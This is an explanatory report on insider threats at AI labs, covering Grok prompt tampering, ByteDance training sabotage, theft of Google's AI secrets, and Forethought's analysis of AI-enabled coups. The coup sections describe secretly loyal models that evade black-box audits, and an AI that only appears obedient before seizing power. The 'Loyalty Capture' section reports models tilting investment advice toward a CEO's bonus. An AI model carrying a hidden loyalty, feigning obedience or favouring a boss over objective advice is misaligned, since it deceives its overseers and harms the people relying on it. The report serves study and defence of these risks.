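The company approved these changes, so this was not insider misuse in the sense of an employee acting behind its back. Musk wanted a less cautious Grok and his company built one, though presumably neither wanted it to praise Hitler. The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by putting political survey questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt. It reported in September 2025 that by 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Musk therefore had only partial control over Grok's answers, even with instructions the company had approved.

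xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and within a day users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering contentious questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians, and saw it look up what Musk had written. He found no instruction to do so in the prompt, and there may have been none. He guessed that the model was using the information that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI to infer that Musk's views were relevant when someone asked for its opinion.

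xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. That is believable, but it also means that favouritism towards an owner is poor evidence of an order from him, or of a hidden loyalty that somebody trained in on purpose. The same problem returned that November, when Grok ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers. Musk blamed users for manipulating it with leading questions.

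### Sabotage at ByteDance

Few people outside a lab would notice damage to a training run, whereas Grok's posts were public. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model. It said nothing publicly until October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media.

ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance said in an internal notice that he had tampered with code to disrupt a research project because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (Chen, 2024, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*). Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation. ByteDance also reported him to two industry anti-fraud bodies and to his university.

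The size of the damage is in dispute. According to rumours, the interference cost tens of millions of dollars and involved more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train models. ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated", as Mo and Goh reported for Reuters, and said the interference had not affected its commercial products. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, 8,000 processors would cost $384,000 a day, or about $11.5 million a month. The damages ByteDance claimed would cover just under three days. A large loss would have embarrassed ByteDance, so it had reason to understate the damage in public, but as a plaintiff it had little reason to claim much less than it lost.

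The Haidian District Court in Beijing accepted the case in November 2024. No judgment seems to have become public, so the sabotage remains an allegation. In December 2024, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave a best-paper award to research on image generation that Tian had led with ByteDance colleagues.

ByteDance hasn't explained publicly how an intern could alter code that other people's training depended on, or who caught him. This kind of sabotage is hard to recognise because training runs often give poor results without any tampering. A saboteur who made a model slightly worse instead of crashing the run could waste weeks of his colleagues' time as they looked for an ordinary bug.

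### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that manages its AI data centres. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded such documents to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied the text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

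Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, and argued at trial that 105 of them contained trade secrets. The secrets described Google's custom AI chips, its systems for linking thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a specialised network card. The material could have helped a company build a data centre for training large models, but the secrets in the indictment did not include any model's weights.

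During the uploads, the chief executive of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023, and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of its documents stated that the company had experience with Google's computing platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

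Google had many of the controls a security consultant would recommend. It logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to people whose work required them, and checked for signs that an employee was logging in from one place while his badge was in another. The indictment may overstate Google's precautions, because prosecutors in a trade-secrets case have to show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the information. But the controls did exist and recorded much of what Ding did, though nobody put the records together for more than a year and a half.

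Suspicion first arose in December 2023, after Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he still had more than 1,000 files in the first account, and later that month he downloaded trade secrets to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned.

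Ding also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building on three days that December to make it look as if he was working there. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he gave notice. Google did not learn until about 29 December that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. The investigator should have made that search three weeks earlier, when Google had already caught Ding moving files and had only his word that there were no others. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before his flight.

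### Why the espionage convictions fell

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Unlike the trade secret counts, the espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

Prosecutors argued that Ding's thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but most of their evidence about the Chinese state came from the autumn of 2023, when he applied to a government talent programme and hoped to win state bodies as customers. At a hearing in June, Judge Vince Chhabria said it was hard to conclude that Ding already intended to work with the Chinese state in April "based on what he did in September or October", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. A prosecutor replied that a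 jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the beginning.

The government could have tied the later evidence to Ding's December 2023 downloads, but Chhabria said it had never argued to the jury that those downloads were thefts. He also doubted that they were, because Ding had already stolen the files and was only moving them, as Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports.

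In August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors may appeal this kind of acquittal, though the standard is demanding.

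Chhabria's reasoning about the dates is persuasive, and it makes the case a weaker example of state espionage, although officials and security advisers still cite it as one. On the evidence that survived, Ding was an employee who wanted to start a business with his employer's designs. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, went further and told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

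On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report. The one-day difference may matter because American immigration law treats a theft conviction more severely when the sentence is a year or longer, and Ding, a permanent resident, could face deportation. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

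News reports disagree about how much the former Google engineer was fined. Mint gives $25,000, while Soha and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, give $2,500. The lower figure has more support, and Miller's outlet, MLex, specialises in legal news. Miller puts the restitution at nearly $190,000. Even the higher fine would be small compared with the value of a working design for an AI supercomputer, so prison, deportation and the loss of a career would deter future thieves more than the fine.

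### The chips that went to Musk's other companies

Ding had to hide what he was doing from Google, but a chief executive can often just give an order. In June 2024 CNBC published internal emails from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Nvidia staff had written in December 2023 that Musk was redirecting 12,000 of its H100 processors from Tesla, the car company he runs, to X. Tesla would receive X's later orders in exchange. CNBC reported that X and xAI therefore got their chips ahead of Tesla, and that the change delayed Tesla's receipt of more than $500 million worth of processors by months.

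Musk replied that "Tesla had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on" and that they would have sat in a warehouse. He said an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would hold 50,000 H100s to train its driving software.

If that is right, the exchange may have done Tesla very little harm. Chips without power or cooling are useless, and directors with no stake in xAI might well have approved the same swap. But Musk had a large say in how quickly Tesla built space for its chips. Even if Tesla couldn't use them yet, an early place in Nvidia's queue was valuable because AI companies were waiting months for processors. Independent directors could have asked X to pay for that place, or looked for data-centre space to rent. The emails CNBC described mention a swap but no payment.

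Musk had a clear conflict of interest. Tesla is a public company that belongs mostly to other shareholders, while X and xAI were private companies under his control. In January 2024, about a month after the Nvidia email, he wrote that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. As Tesla's chief executive, he owed the company a duty of loyalty and was not free to take its opportunities elsewhere while he still ran it. Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware in June 2024, alleging that he had breached that duty by founding xAI and diverting staff and resources to it.

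Whether the chip transfer was misuse depends largely on what Tesla's board knew and approved, which is not public. Investors learned of the transfer from a supplier's emails. Cases involving executives may typically come to light this way, because executives can influence what their own company records and discloses but have less control over the files of companies they deal with.

### How did anyone find out?

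The closest cases from 2026 concern information rather than changes to a model. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, was accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. Wired reported in February that OpenAI had dismissed a different employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

| Case | Access used | Check that failed | Who exposed it | How long it took |
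|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Editing the system prompt | Nobody else had to approve the change, by xAI's account | Users who read Grok's displayed reasoning | Less than a week after the model's release |
| Grok, May 2025 | Editing the system prompt | Someone bypassed code review | Users and a reporter | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | The company's own control of prompts and code | Testing before release | Users | About two days after the prompt update |
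| ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | Changing training code | Not public | Not public; rumours forced the company to comment | About two months from dismissal to public statement |
| Ding, 2022–2023 | Reading confidential documents | Google logged activity but did not connect the signs | Google, after it learned of his investor pitch | 19 months from the first upload |
| Tesla's chips, 2023–2024 | A chief executive's authority over orders | Board oversight, if the directors did not know | CNBC, from Nvidia's emails | About six months |

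How quickly each act was detected seems to have depended more on how visible its effects were than on how strong the controls were. xAI's review process was weaker than Google's security, but millions of people could see what Grok wrote. Ding's copying at Google changed nothing that a customer or colleague would notice. The table may also make the prompt changes look easier to catch than they are, since people noticed the May change only because it intruded on conversations about baseball.

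Public cases are a biased sample, and the bias can be large. Suppose, hypothetically, that insiders make 10 clumsy changes to chatbots and secretly copy files 100 times, and that the public learns of 90% of the changes and 5% of the thefts. Newspapers would report nine changes and five thefts, so the changes would look almost twice as common even though the thefts were ten times as frequent. The real bias may be larger, because a lab that catches an insider can dismiss him and keep quiet about it, as ByteDance did with its intern until rumours began, and a careful executive may never be caught.

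## Could the head of a lab use its AI to seize power?

Musk had only partial control over Grok's answers, even when his company changed its instructions openly. Taking over a country would require much tighter control of a much more capable system. There is no public evidence that a lab's chief executive has attempted to take over a country. The worry is about AI that labs may build in the coming years. The fullest account of it is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research institute that studies AI strategy.

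An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human helpers. The argument for taking the possibility seriously has five premises:

1. People who seize a state, or hold on to one, need many others to help them, and those others can refuse.
2. AI will become able to do the helpers' work, including the soldiers'.
3. Armies, governments and labs will give it that work.
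4. A few people may end up controlling the AI.
5. At least one of them will be willing to use it to take power.

Most of the routes to power in the report depend on all five premises being true. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high", but the premises support the claim that such a coup could become possible more strongly than the claim that it is likely.

### Why coups have needed so many helpers

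In the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson used Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Singh thinks that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join whichever side will win. A plotter therefore has to make them all expect his victory. He may capture a radio station and announce that the generals support him, or gather the generals, declare that they have all agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest if the other soldiers can't find out what their comrades think.

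Civilians can still make the country ungovernable. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so many people were unhappy with how they governed. In an executive coup, an elected leader dismantles the checks on his own power. This also requires cooperation, from judges, legislators and officials, and usually an ideology that gives them a reason to go along.

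Helpers also endanger the plotter because any of them may talk. Suppose that each has a 95% chance of keeping quiet and decides independently. A plot of 50 people then has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of staying secret, while a plot of five has about a 77% chance. A leader who replaced 45 of the 50 with obedient AI systems would therefore gain much from the added secrecy, even if the systems did the work no better than the people.

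### The three risk factors

Forethought's April 2025 report considers AI that can beat the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The report said this was far beyond the systems of the time, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might surpass human experts within five or ten years. It identifies three ways a few people could use such AI to gain political power.

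One possibility is that institutions openly make their AI loyal to whoever leads them. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and an army that feared a rival might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order. Davidson told Filan he was not confident that American law forbids an army of such robots, though he thinks it would defeat the Constitution's purpose. In a lab, building AI with this kind of loyalty could look like good management. Forethought imagines a lab that trains an engineering AI to follow any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity.

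Another risk factor is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to advance a particular person's or group's interests. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* specifies that someone must have caused the disposition intentionally and not disclosed it. By that definition, Grok's habit of looking up Musk's posts was a secret loyalty only if someone at xAI put it there deliberately. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues that the agenda summarises, calls the person who benefits the principal. A narrow loyalty affects a model's behaviour only in particular circumstances. A coup would probably need something closer to a broad loyalty, which would let the model decide when and how to help its principal.

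*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box testing mostly failed to find narrow secret loyalties deliberately built into models. A loyalty that could support a coup would also have to work in situations that whoever planted it had not foreseen, and carry over into later models. Forethought wrote in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. It expects this to become much easier once AI does the research.

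Kwon and colleagues define loyalty by whose interests a model's outputs and actions advance, so a model could have a secret loyalty without having feelings or a lasting self. One reader of *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the word "loyalty" suits language models, because they lack the continuity of a human life. That is a fair reason not to imagine a model as a devoted servant, but the definition doesn't depend on such continuity.

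The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Even if no army uses AI soldiers, a few people might have AI advisers, hackers and weapons designers far better than anyone else's. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that competition may lead those companies to release less. Forethought adds that a chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. Outsiders might not know it existed.

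The three can reinforce one another. Forethought worries most about a lab executive whose AI research systems openly obey him. He could order them to make later models secretly loyal to him, and no human employee would need to know.

### From running a lab to running a country

Unlike a president, the head of a lab has no legal claim to command the army, so he would need either secrecy or an enormous technical advantage to seize power. Davidson told Filan that coups by companies are "necessarily more of a speculative idea". The precedents he offered were American companies in much poorer countries, such as a fruit company that arranged a military coup to protect its business.

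Forethought describes several ways a lab's leader could seize power. In one, an executive makes his lab's internal AI secretly loyal to him, that AI helps design military systems with the same loyalty, and the army buys them without discovering it. In another, he uses hacking tools far better than the government's to take over existing military robots. A third doesn't require the army to have adopted AI. A company automates its own research and then most physical work, earns trillions of dollars and builds vast numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons.

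The factory route seems the least plausible. Forethought says secrecy would be far easier without human workers, but its example involves a huge industrial base. A government that noticed it growing would have time to inspect it or cut off its electricity. Secretly loyal military systems would give much less warning, because buying them would look like ordinary procurement.

A state might respond by taking over the labs, but that could make the danger worse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the United States merges frontier development into a single project, and the official in charge makes every later system secretly loyal to himself. No other organisation has AI capable of detecting this. Forethought therefore advises against merging the labs unless it is needed to reduce some other risk.

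### Would rivals, soldiers or employees stop it?

One objection is that if several labs have models of similar ability, a government can use one lab's AI to check another's. Davidson knows of no arms maker that has staged a coup, and he thinks one reason is that armies buy from several suppliers, who would all have to conspire. He expects AI to be more concentrated, with perhaps one to three leading companies. In 2026 the leading American labs were still close in ability, and the Pentagon quickly found another supplier when it broke with Anthropic, so for now the evidence favours the objection.

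Forethought replies that a small lead may suddenly become a large one when AI begins to automate AI research. For example, if one lab reaches this point two weeks before its nearest rival and its research then runs ten times as fast, it will make 20 weeks of progress at the old rate before the rival gets there. Nobody knows whether research could accelerate that much, since experiments also need compute, which extra AI researchers wouldn't provide. But that possibility makes today's close race weak evidence about how the labs will compare later.

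Davidson also thinks arms makers behave well because they need soldiers to use their weapons, and soldiers are committed to the rule of law. In his view, autonomous weapons would remove that protection, because a company could then supply the whole fighting force. He says the plotter would need to control only 10% of the machines if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

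That number also depends on human soldiers standing aside. According to Singh's theory, they do so when they believe their comrades have joined the coup. They would have less reason to believe this if the forces in the street were machines led by a businessman with no military rank. Forethought answers that the plotter could hack military communications or control an AI adviser that officers rely on, and tell everyone that the coup had already succeeded. This might work if most officers used the same adviser, so an army has good reason to buy several.

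Forethought predicted that militaries would feel pressure to give AI this kind of work quickly. The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons fits that prediction, though rejecting a contract clause is a much smaller step than building an army of robots.

A lab may also have no control over a model once the military has deployed it, as Anthropic's unrebutted evidence in the California case indicates. To take command of the Pentagon's AI, the chief executive of such a lab would have to train a hidden loyalty into the model before delivery or hack into the system afterwards.

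Employees could refuse to help, resign or warn the authorities. In 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had, though they used it to bring back their chief executive rather than to restrain him. Forethought doubts that employees will keep this power, because labs intend to automate their jobs. jhallard thinks automation would make it easier for a government to seize a lab, and it would help a lab's head seize power just as much.

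The AI might also reveal the plot. If a model is willing to cooperate, nearly all its copies will be, unlike human helpers, who decide separately. But models are erratic, and a big plot would involve many tasks. If a model alerts someone outside the plot once in every 1,000 tasks on average, the chance of completing 10,000 tasks without an alert is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. It also assumes that the plotter can't intercept the alerts, but he might be able to if he runs the company that receives them.

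A plotter must also trust the AI. He would be foolish to give an army to an AI that obviously had goals of its own. Forethought points out that the AI might only appear obedient, in which case he could succeed for a while before it took power from him. Better research on making AI follow instructions would not prevent these coups, because it would help the AI's developers keep control of it, including any who wanted to seize power.

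Davidson defends the last premise, that somebody would be willing to attempt a coup, by comparing coups with terrorism. He told Filan that very few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of them will have a great deal of control over AI. This shows that ambition is common, but it doesn't show that a rich executive would risk prison for treason. Forethought argues more convincingly that many leaders may be opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take an easy chance. If so, removing the easy chances would prevent most attempts.

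### Could preventing coups do harm?

Some critics accept the danger but question how leaders would respond to it. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post that announced the report, one reader raised the possibility, without predicting it, that leaders who took the risk seriously might install their own allies to supervise the labs or speed up the race with China. Another replied that only one small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone would do better to cooperate in preventing a coup. That is sound advice for most people, but a president who already controls the government may expect to win.

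A different objection compares a human dictator with AI that seizes power for itself. Suppose a dictator would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A coup that reliably prevented an AI takeover would then be the lesser evil whenever the chance of a takeover was above 10%. On those assumptions, work to stop coups could do harm.

The weak point is the word "reliably". One reply in the discussion argued that a person who used AI to seize a country would be giving the AI an ideal chance to take over, since few humans would be willing to help control it. If the AI still returned power to that person, it was probably already obedient, and a takeover had never been very likely. Audits for hidden goals would reduce both dangers, but the same reply conceded that some measures against coups could raise the risk from AI itself, so each measure needs its own assessment.

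### Do models already favour the boss?

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, November 2026) tested a much milder form of loyalty by asking eight models for investment advice on behalf of a fictional company. The company's chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000, and in the other half to miss it by $30,000.

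In 5,757 successful trials, So and Imas had models recommend how much to spend on three decisions. Cutting a research programme would add $75,000 to that year's operating income, and postponing a marketing campaign would add $80,000. Either could save the bonus but harm the company's future. The third decision, buying equipment, did not affect the target and served as a placebo. Two sentences in the system prompt specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The instructions called for objective advice, and nobody asked the model to protect the bonus.

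Scores here run from 0, for funding the project in full, to 100, for cutting it completely; the original scale runs from 0 to 1. When the bonus was at risk, the score on the research and marketing decisions rose by 8.1 points for models that reported to the chief executive, 3.5 for those that reported to the board and 4.3 for those that reported to the auditor. Equipment purchases showed no such effect.

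Some of the rise may be a reasonable response to a company that is short of income, so the best measure of loyalty is the difference between the chief executive's models and the auditor's:

8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points.

On these budgets, that is about $3,000. If models always recommended either everything or nothing, it would equal about one changed recommendation in 26. The result also misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, because a gap this large in the predicted direction would appear about 6.5% of the time even if the reporting line made no difference. Comparing the chief executive's models with the board's and the auditor's together gave a gap of 4.2 points, which meets that standard.

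A follow-up with four models gives stronger support. All four reported to the chief executive, but in some trials the bonus belonged to another executive. Their scores rose by 12.2 points when the chief executive stood to gain and by 4.2 points when the other executive did.

The effect varied widely between models. Five shifted by between 9.5 and 18.8 points when they reported to the chief executive and his bonus was at risk: xAI's Grok 3 Mini, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, DeepSeek R1, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3 80B. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant shift. The experiment doesn't show which training practices explain the difference. Although So and Imas call all eight models "frontier", several were small or old by April 2026, when the main trials were run, so the results may not apply to the labs' best systems.

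In a second follow-up, So and Imas told the models how much future value a cut would destroy, and found a gap of 7.8 points. Nearly all of it arose because models working for the auditor became more reluctant to cut when the bonus was at risk. So and Imas excluded DeepSeek R1 from this figure after seeing that its results were strongly in the opposite direction. With DeepSeek included, the gap was 4.2 points.

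The experiment is relevant to the claim that AI may become loyal to institutional leaders. Forethought expects leaders to push for such loyalty, but in this experiment some models tended to favour their supervisor without being asked to. However, the study covers only one kind of business decision and has no human advisers for comparison, and many employees might do the same. Cutting a research budget to suit a supervisor also doesn't show that a model would break the law, deceive an auditor or help to overthrow a government.

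The bias was also fairly easy to reduce. When So and Imas told the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice, the effect of putting the bonus at risk fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to identify conflicts helped less, and asking the models to consider all stakeholders barely helped. An executive who wanted biased advice could leave out the specific warning.

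### Why open and secret loyalty need different remedies

If an army openly builds robots that obey the president in all circumstances, even a perfect test would only confirm that they work as designed, so the remedy has to be political and legal. Forethought suggests that military AI should refuse illegal orders, and that no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Large operations could require several officers' approval, or a different officer could command each group of machines. Because the robots' loyalty is visible, people can argue for such limits, but they may lose, especially if a popular leader argues for loyal robots during a war.

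Even excellent rules that everyone has agreed on may not help against a secretly loyal model, because it will appear to follow them. Splitting command among ten generals achieves little if all ten groups of robots will obey someone else when he calls on them. The remedies are to prevent tampering with the model during training and to look for signs of it. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the training data and code as well as the finished model, because questioning the model may not be enough.

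*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more optimistic about detection. It argues that secret loyalties should be easier to guard against than hidden goals that arise by accident, partly because there are only a few people an AI might plausibly be loyal to. Different companies' models are also unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so one can check another. This check is lost if a government buys all its AI from one lab, or if a single lab's AI helps to design everyone's weapons.

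Neither kind of remedy deals with exclusive access, since even a model with no improper loyalty can give its only user an overwhelming advantage. Forethought recommends letting more people use the most capable systems, or at least watch how others use them. Anthropic's briefings to federal agencies on Mythos were a small step toward this. Wider access carries its own risk, because terrorists may also be able to do harm with tools that would be dangerous under one executive's control. Forethought would therefore make strategic advice widely available, but give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems and have several government bodies supervise military research.

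## Which security measures hold against a coerced insider or a powerful one?

A lab's security has to cope with both engineers acting under threat and executives who can overrule the security team. A lab can protect itself from a threatened engineer mainly by making sure that she can't do much harm alone. But many controls that work well against engineers depend on executives' consent, so restraining an executive requires someone the executive can't dismiss.

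### Five levels of security

Much of the discussion of lab security uses five levels that RAND (2024) proposed in its report on protecting model weights, after interviewing more than 30 experts. Each level is defined by the attackers a lab should be able to stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table's estimates of attackers' resources come from *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden tampering with models.

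| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – | A log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | – | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | About 10 professionals and up to $1 million | Two approvers for sensitive code, background checks, narrow interfaces to the weights |
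| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million | A 24-hour review delay, logs that hardware protects, vetting of investors |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people over several years and up to $1 billion | Nobody works alone with the system; guards for key staff |

The scheme first addresses insider threats at level 3. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a lab that has stopped at level 2.

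RAND also asked its experts how likely each kind of attack would be to succeed against an average technology company with level 1 security. They put extortion's chance of success at no more than 20% for amateurs and opportunistic hackers, 60% to 80% for attackers at levels 3 and 4, and more than 80% for the most capable states. Bribery got the same scores. These are rough averages of expert opinion, and "success" means only that the attack brought someone closer to the weights. Even so, the estimates suggest that a lab should worry about threats to its staff well before it worries about elite foreign hackers.

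The levels cover only the theft or copying of weights. In principle, a lab could do well on all of them and still leave its system prompts and training data open to tampering.

### Where the labs stand

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies, eleven of which covered the security of model weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. But such policies mostly describe what a company will do once its models become more dangerous, so they are weaker evidence of what it has already done.

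Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones as models become able to automate AI research. Anthropic uses its own scale, and in May 2025 it announced that it had applied a stricter standard to its new model, with two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Shortly before the announcement, it had amended the standard to exclude threats from employees who could get access to the systems that process the weights. These are the employees a coercer would most want to reach. Anthropic may still have monitored them, but it could meet the standard without protecting against them.

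Outsiders mostly have to guess at the labs' real security levels, which *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes as "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, though labs would probably scale this back. A lab that still has weights on researchers' laptops has not fully reached level 2.

Level 5 will take longer to reach. In 2024 RAND judged that it was not yet possible and expected that labs would need help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. In May 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* still left open whether a private company could screen its staff well enough without the government.

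### What a frightened employee cannot hand over

A coerced employee can hand over only what she has access to, so at level 3 RAND would stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. Most would use a narrow interface that accepts text and returns the model's answer. Researchers who need more freedom could run their own code next to the weights, but the system would limit how much data came out.

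RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. Some frontier models take up at least a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), so one person would need about 83 years to remove a model of that size. RAND recommends a wide margin because part of a model might be worth stealing. Under this quota, removing even a tenth of the model would take more than eight years. At level 4 the limit is physical, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster, so changing someone's software permissions would not lift it.

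Confidential computing protects the weights while a model is running. The chip creates an encryption key and never releases it. It decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that runs only code the lab has checked and signed. Only the model's answers leave that area, so an engineer who runs the machine never sees the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, but the versions available for AI chips in 2024 were immature and didn't protect against physical attacks. For level 5, RAND proposes storing the weights in a tamper-proof device that can run or adjust the model but can't output them. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites already guard their most important keys in a similar way, but in 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI.

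These limits discourage threats only if the person making the threat knows about them. A gang that wrongly believes an engineer can copy the weights may hurt her anyway. RAND sensibly advises labs at level 4 to keep the details of their weight security secret. A lab can do that and still announce that no employee acting alone can remove a model.

Know-how is much harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that people can pass on some research secrets in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. An intimidated researcher could therefore reveal such secrets however well the lab protects its weights.

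### Two approvers and one employer

Two-person authorisation requires two people to approve a sensitive action. RAND applies it to changes in security code from level 3, and says no system feature may let one person skip it. Making each full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of information security.

The US military has long used a similar rule for nuclear weapons, so that nobody is alone with one. It also screens and monitors the people who handle these weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, which RAND takes as the model for vetting staff with direct access to weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes much the same approach. It sorts staff into five tiers and includes interviews with employees and their referees for the top two. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive area without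 an escort, and even they must go in pairs.

A second approver helps most when the two decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each gives way to pressure with probability *p* = 0.1. If their decisions are independent, both give way with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the decisions have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same, the probability is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

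At *r* = 0.5 this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, more than five times the independent figure. At *r* = 1 it is 0.1, so the second approver adds no protection.

A chief executive who employs both approvers raises *r*, because both get the same order and fear dismissal. He probably raises *p* as well. If each would give way to him half the time and *r* is still 0.5, the chance that both do is 0.375. Adding a third subordinate may not help much. Adding an outsider who gives way with probability 0.1, whatever the other two do, would reduce the earlier 0.055 to 0.0055.

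Outside coercers can also raise *r*. A lab should avoid pairing approvers whom one threat could reach, such as a married couple.

The military's two-person rule applies to the crews and custodians of nuclear weapons, but an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A lab that copies the rule for its engineers may likewise leave its chief executive free to act alone.

### Delays and logs

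At level 4, RAND would require reviewers to wait at least 24 hours before approving a proposed change to the code that guards the weights. The delay is meant to stop an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. It would also give a threatened employee time to tell someone, and her colleagues time to ask why she wants the change.

Delays make the most sense for actions that a lab can't undo, such as releasing a copy of the weights. But a delay could do harm in an emergency. When Grok began praising Hitler, xAI needed to change the chatbot's prompt at once. A lab could let staff restore an earlier approved prompt immediately but make them wait to introduce a new one.

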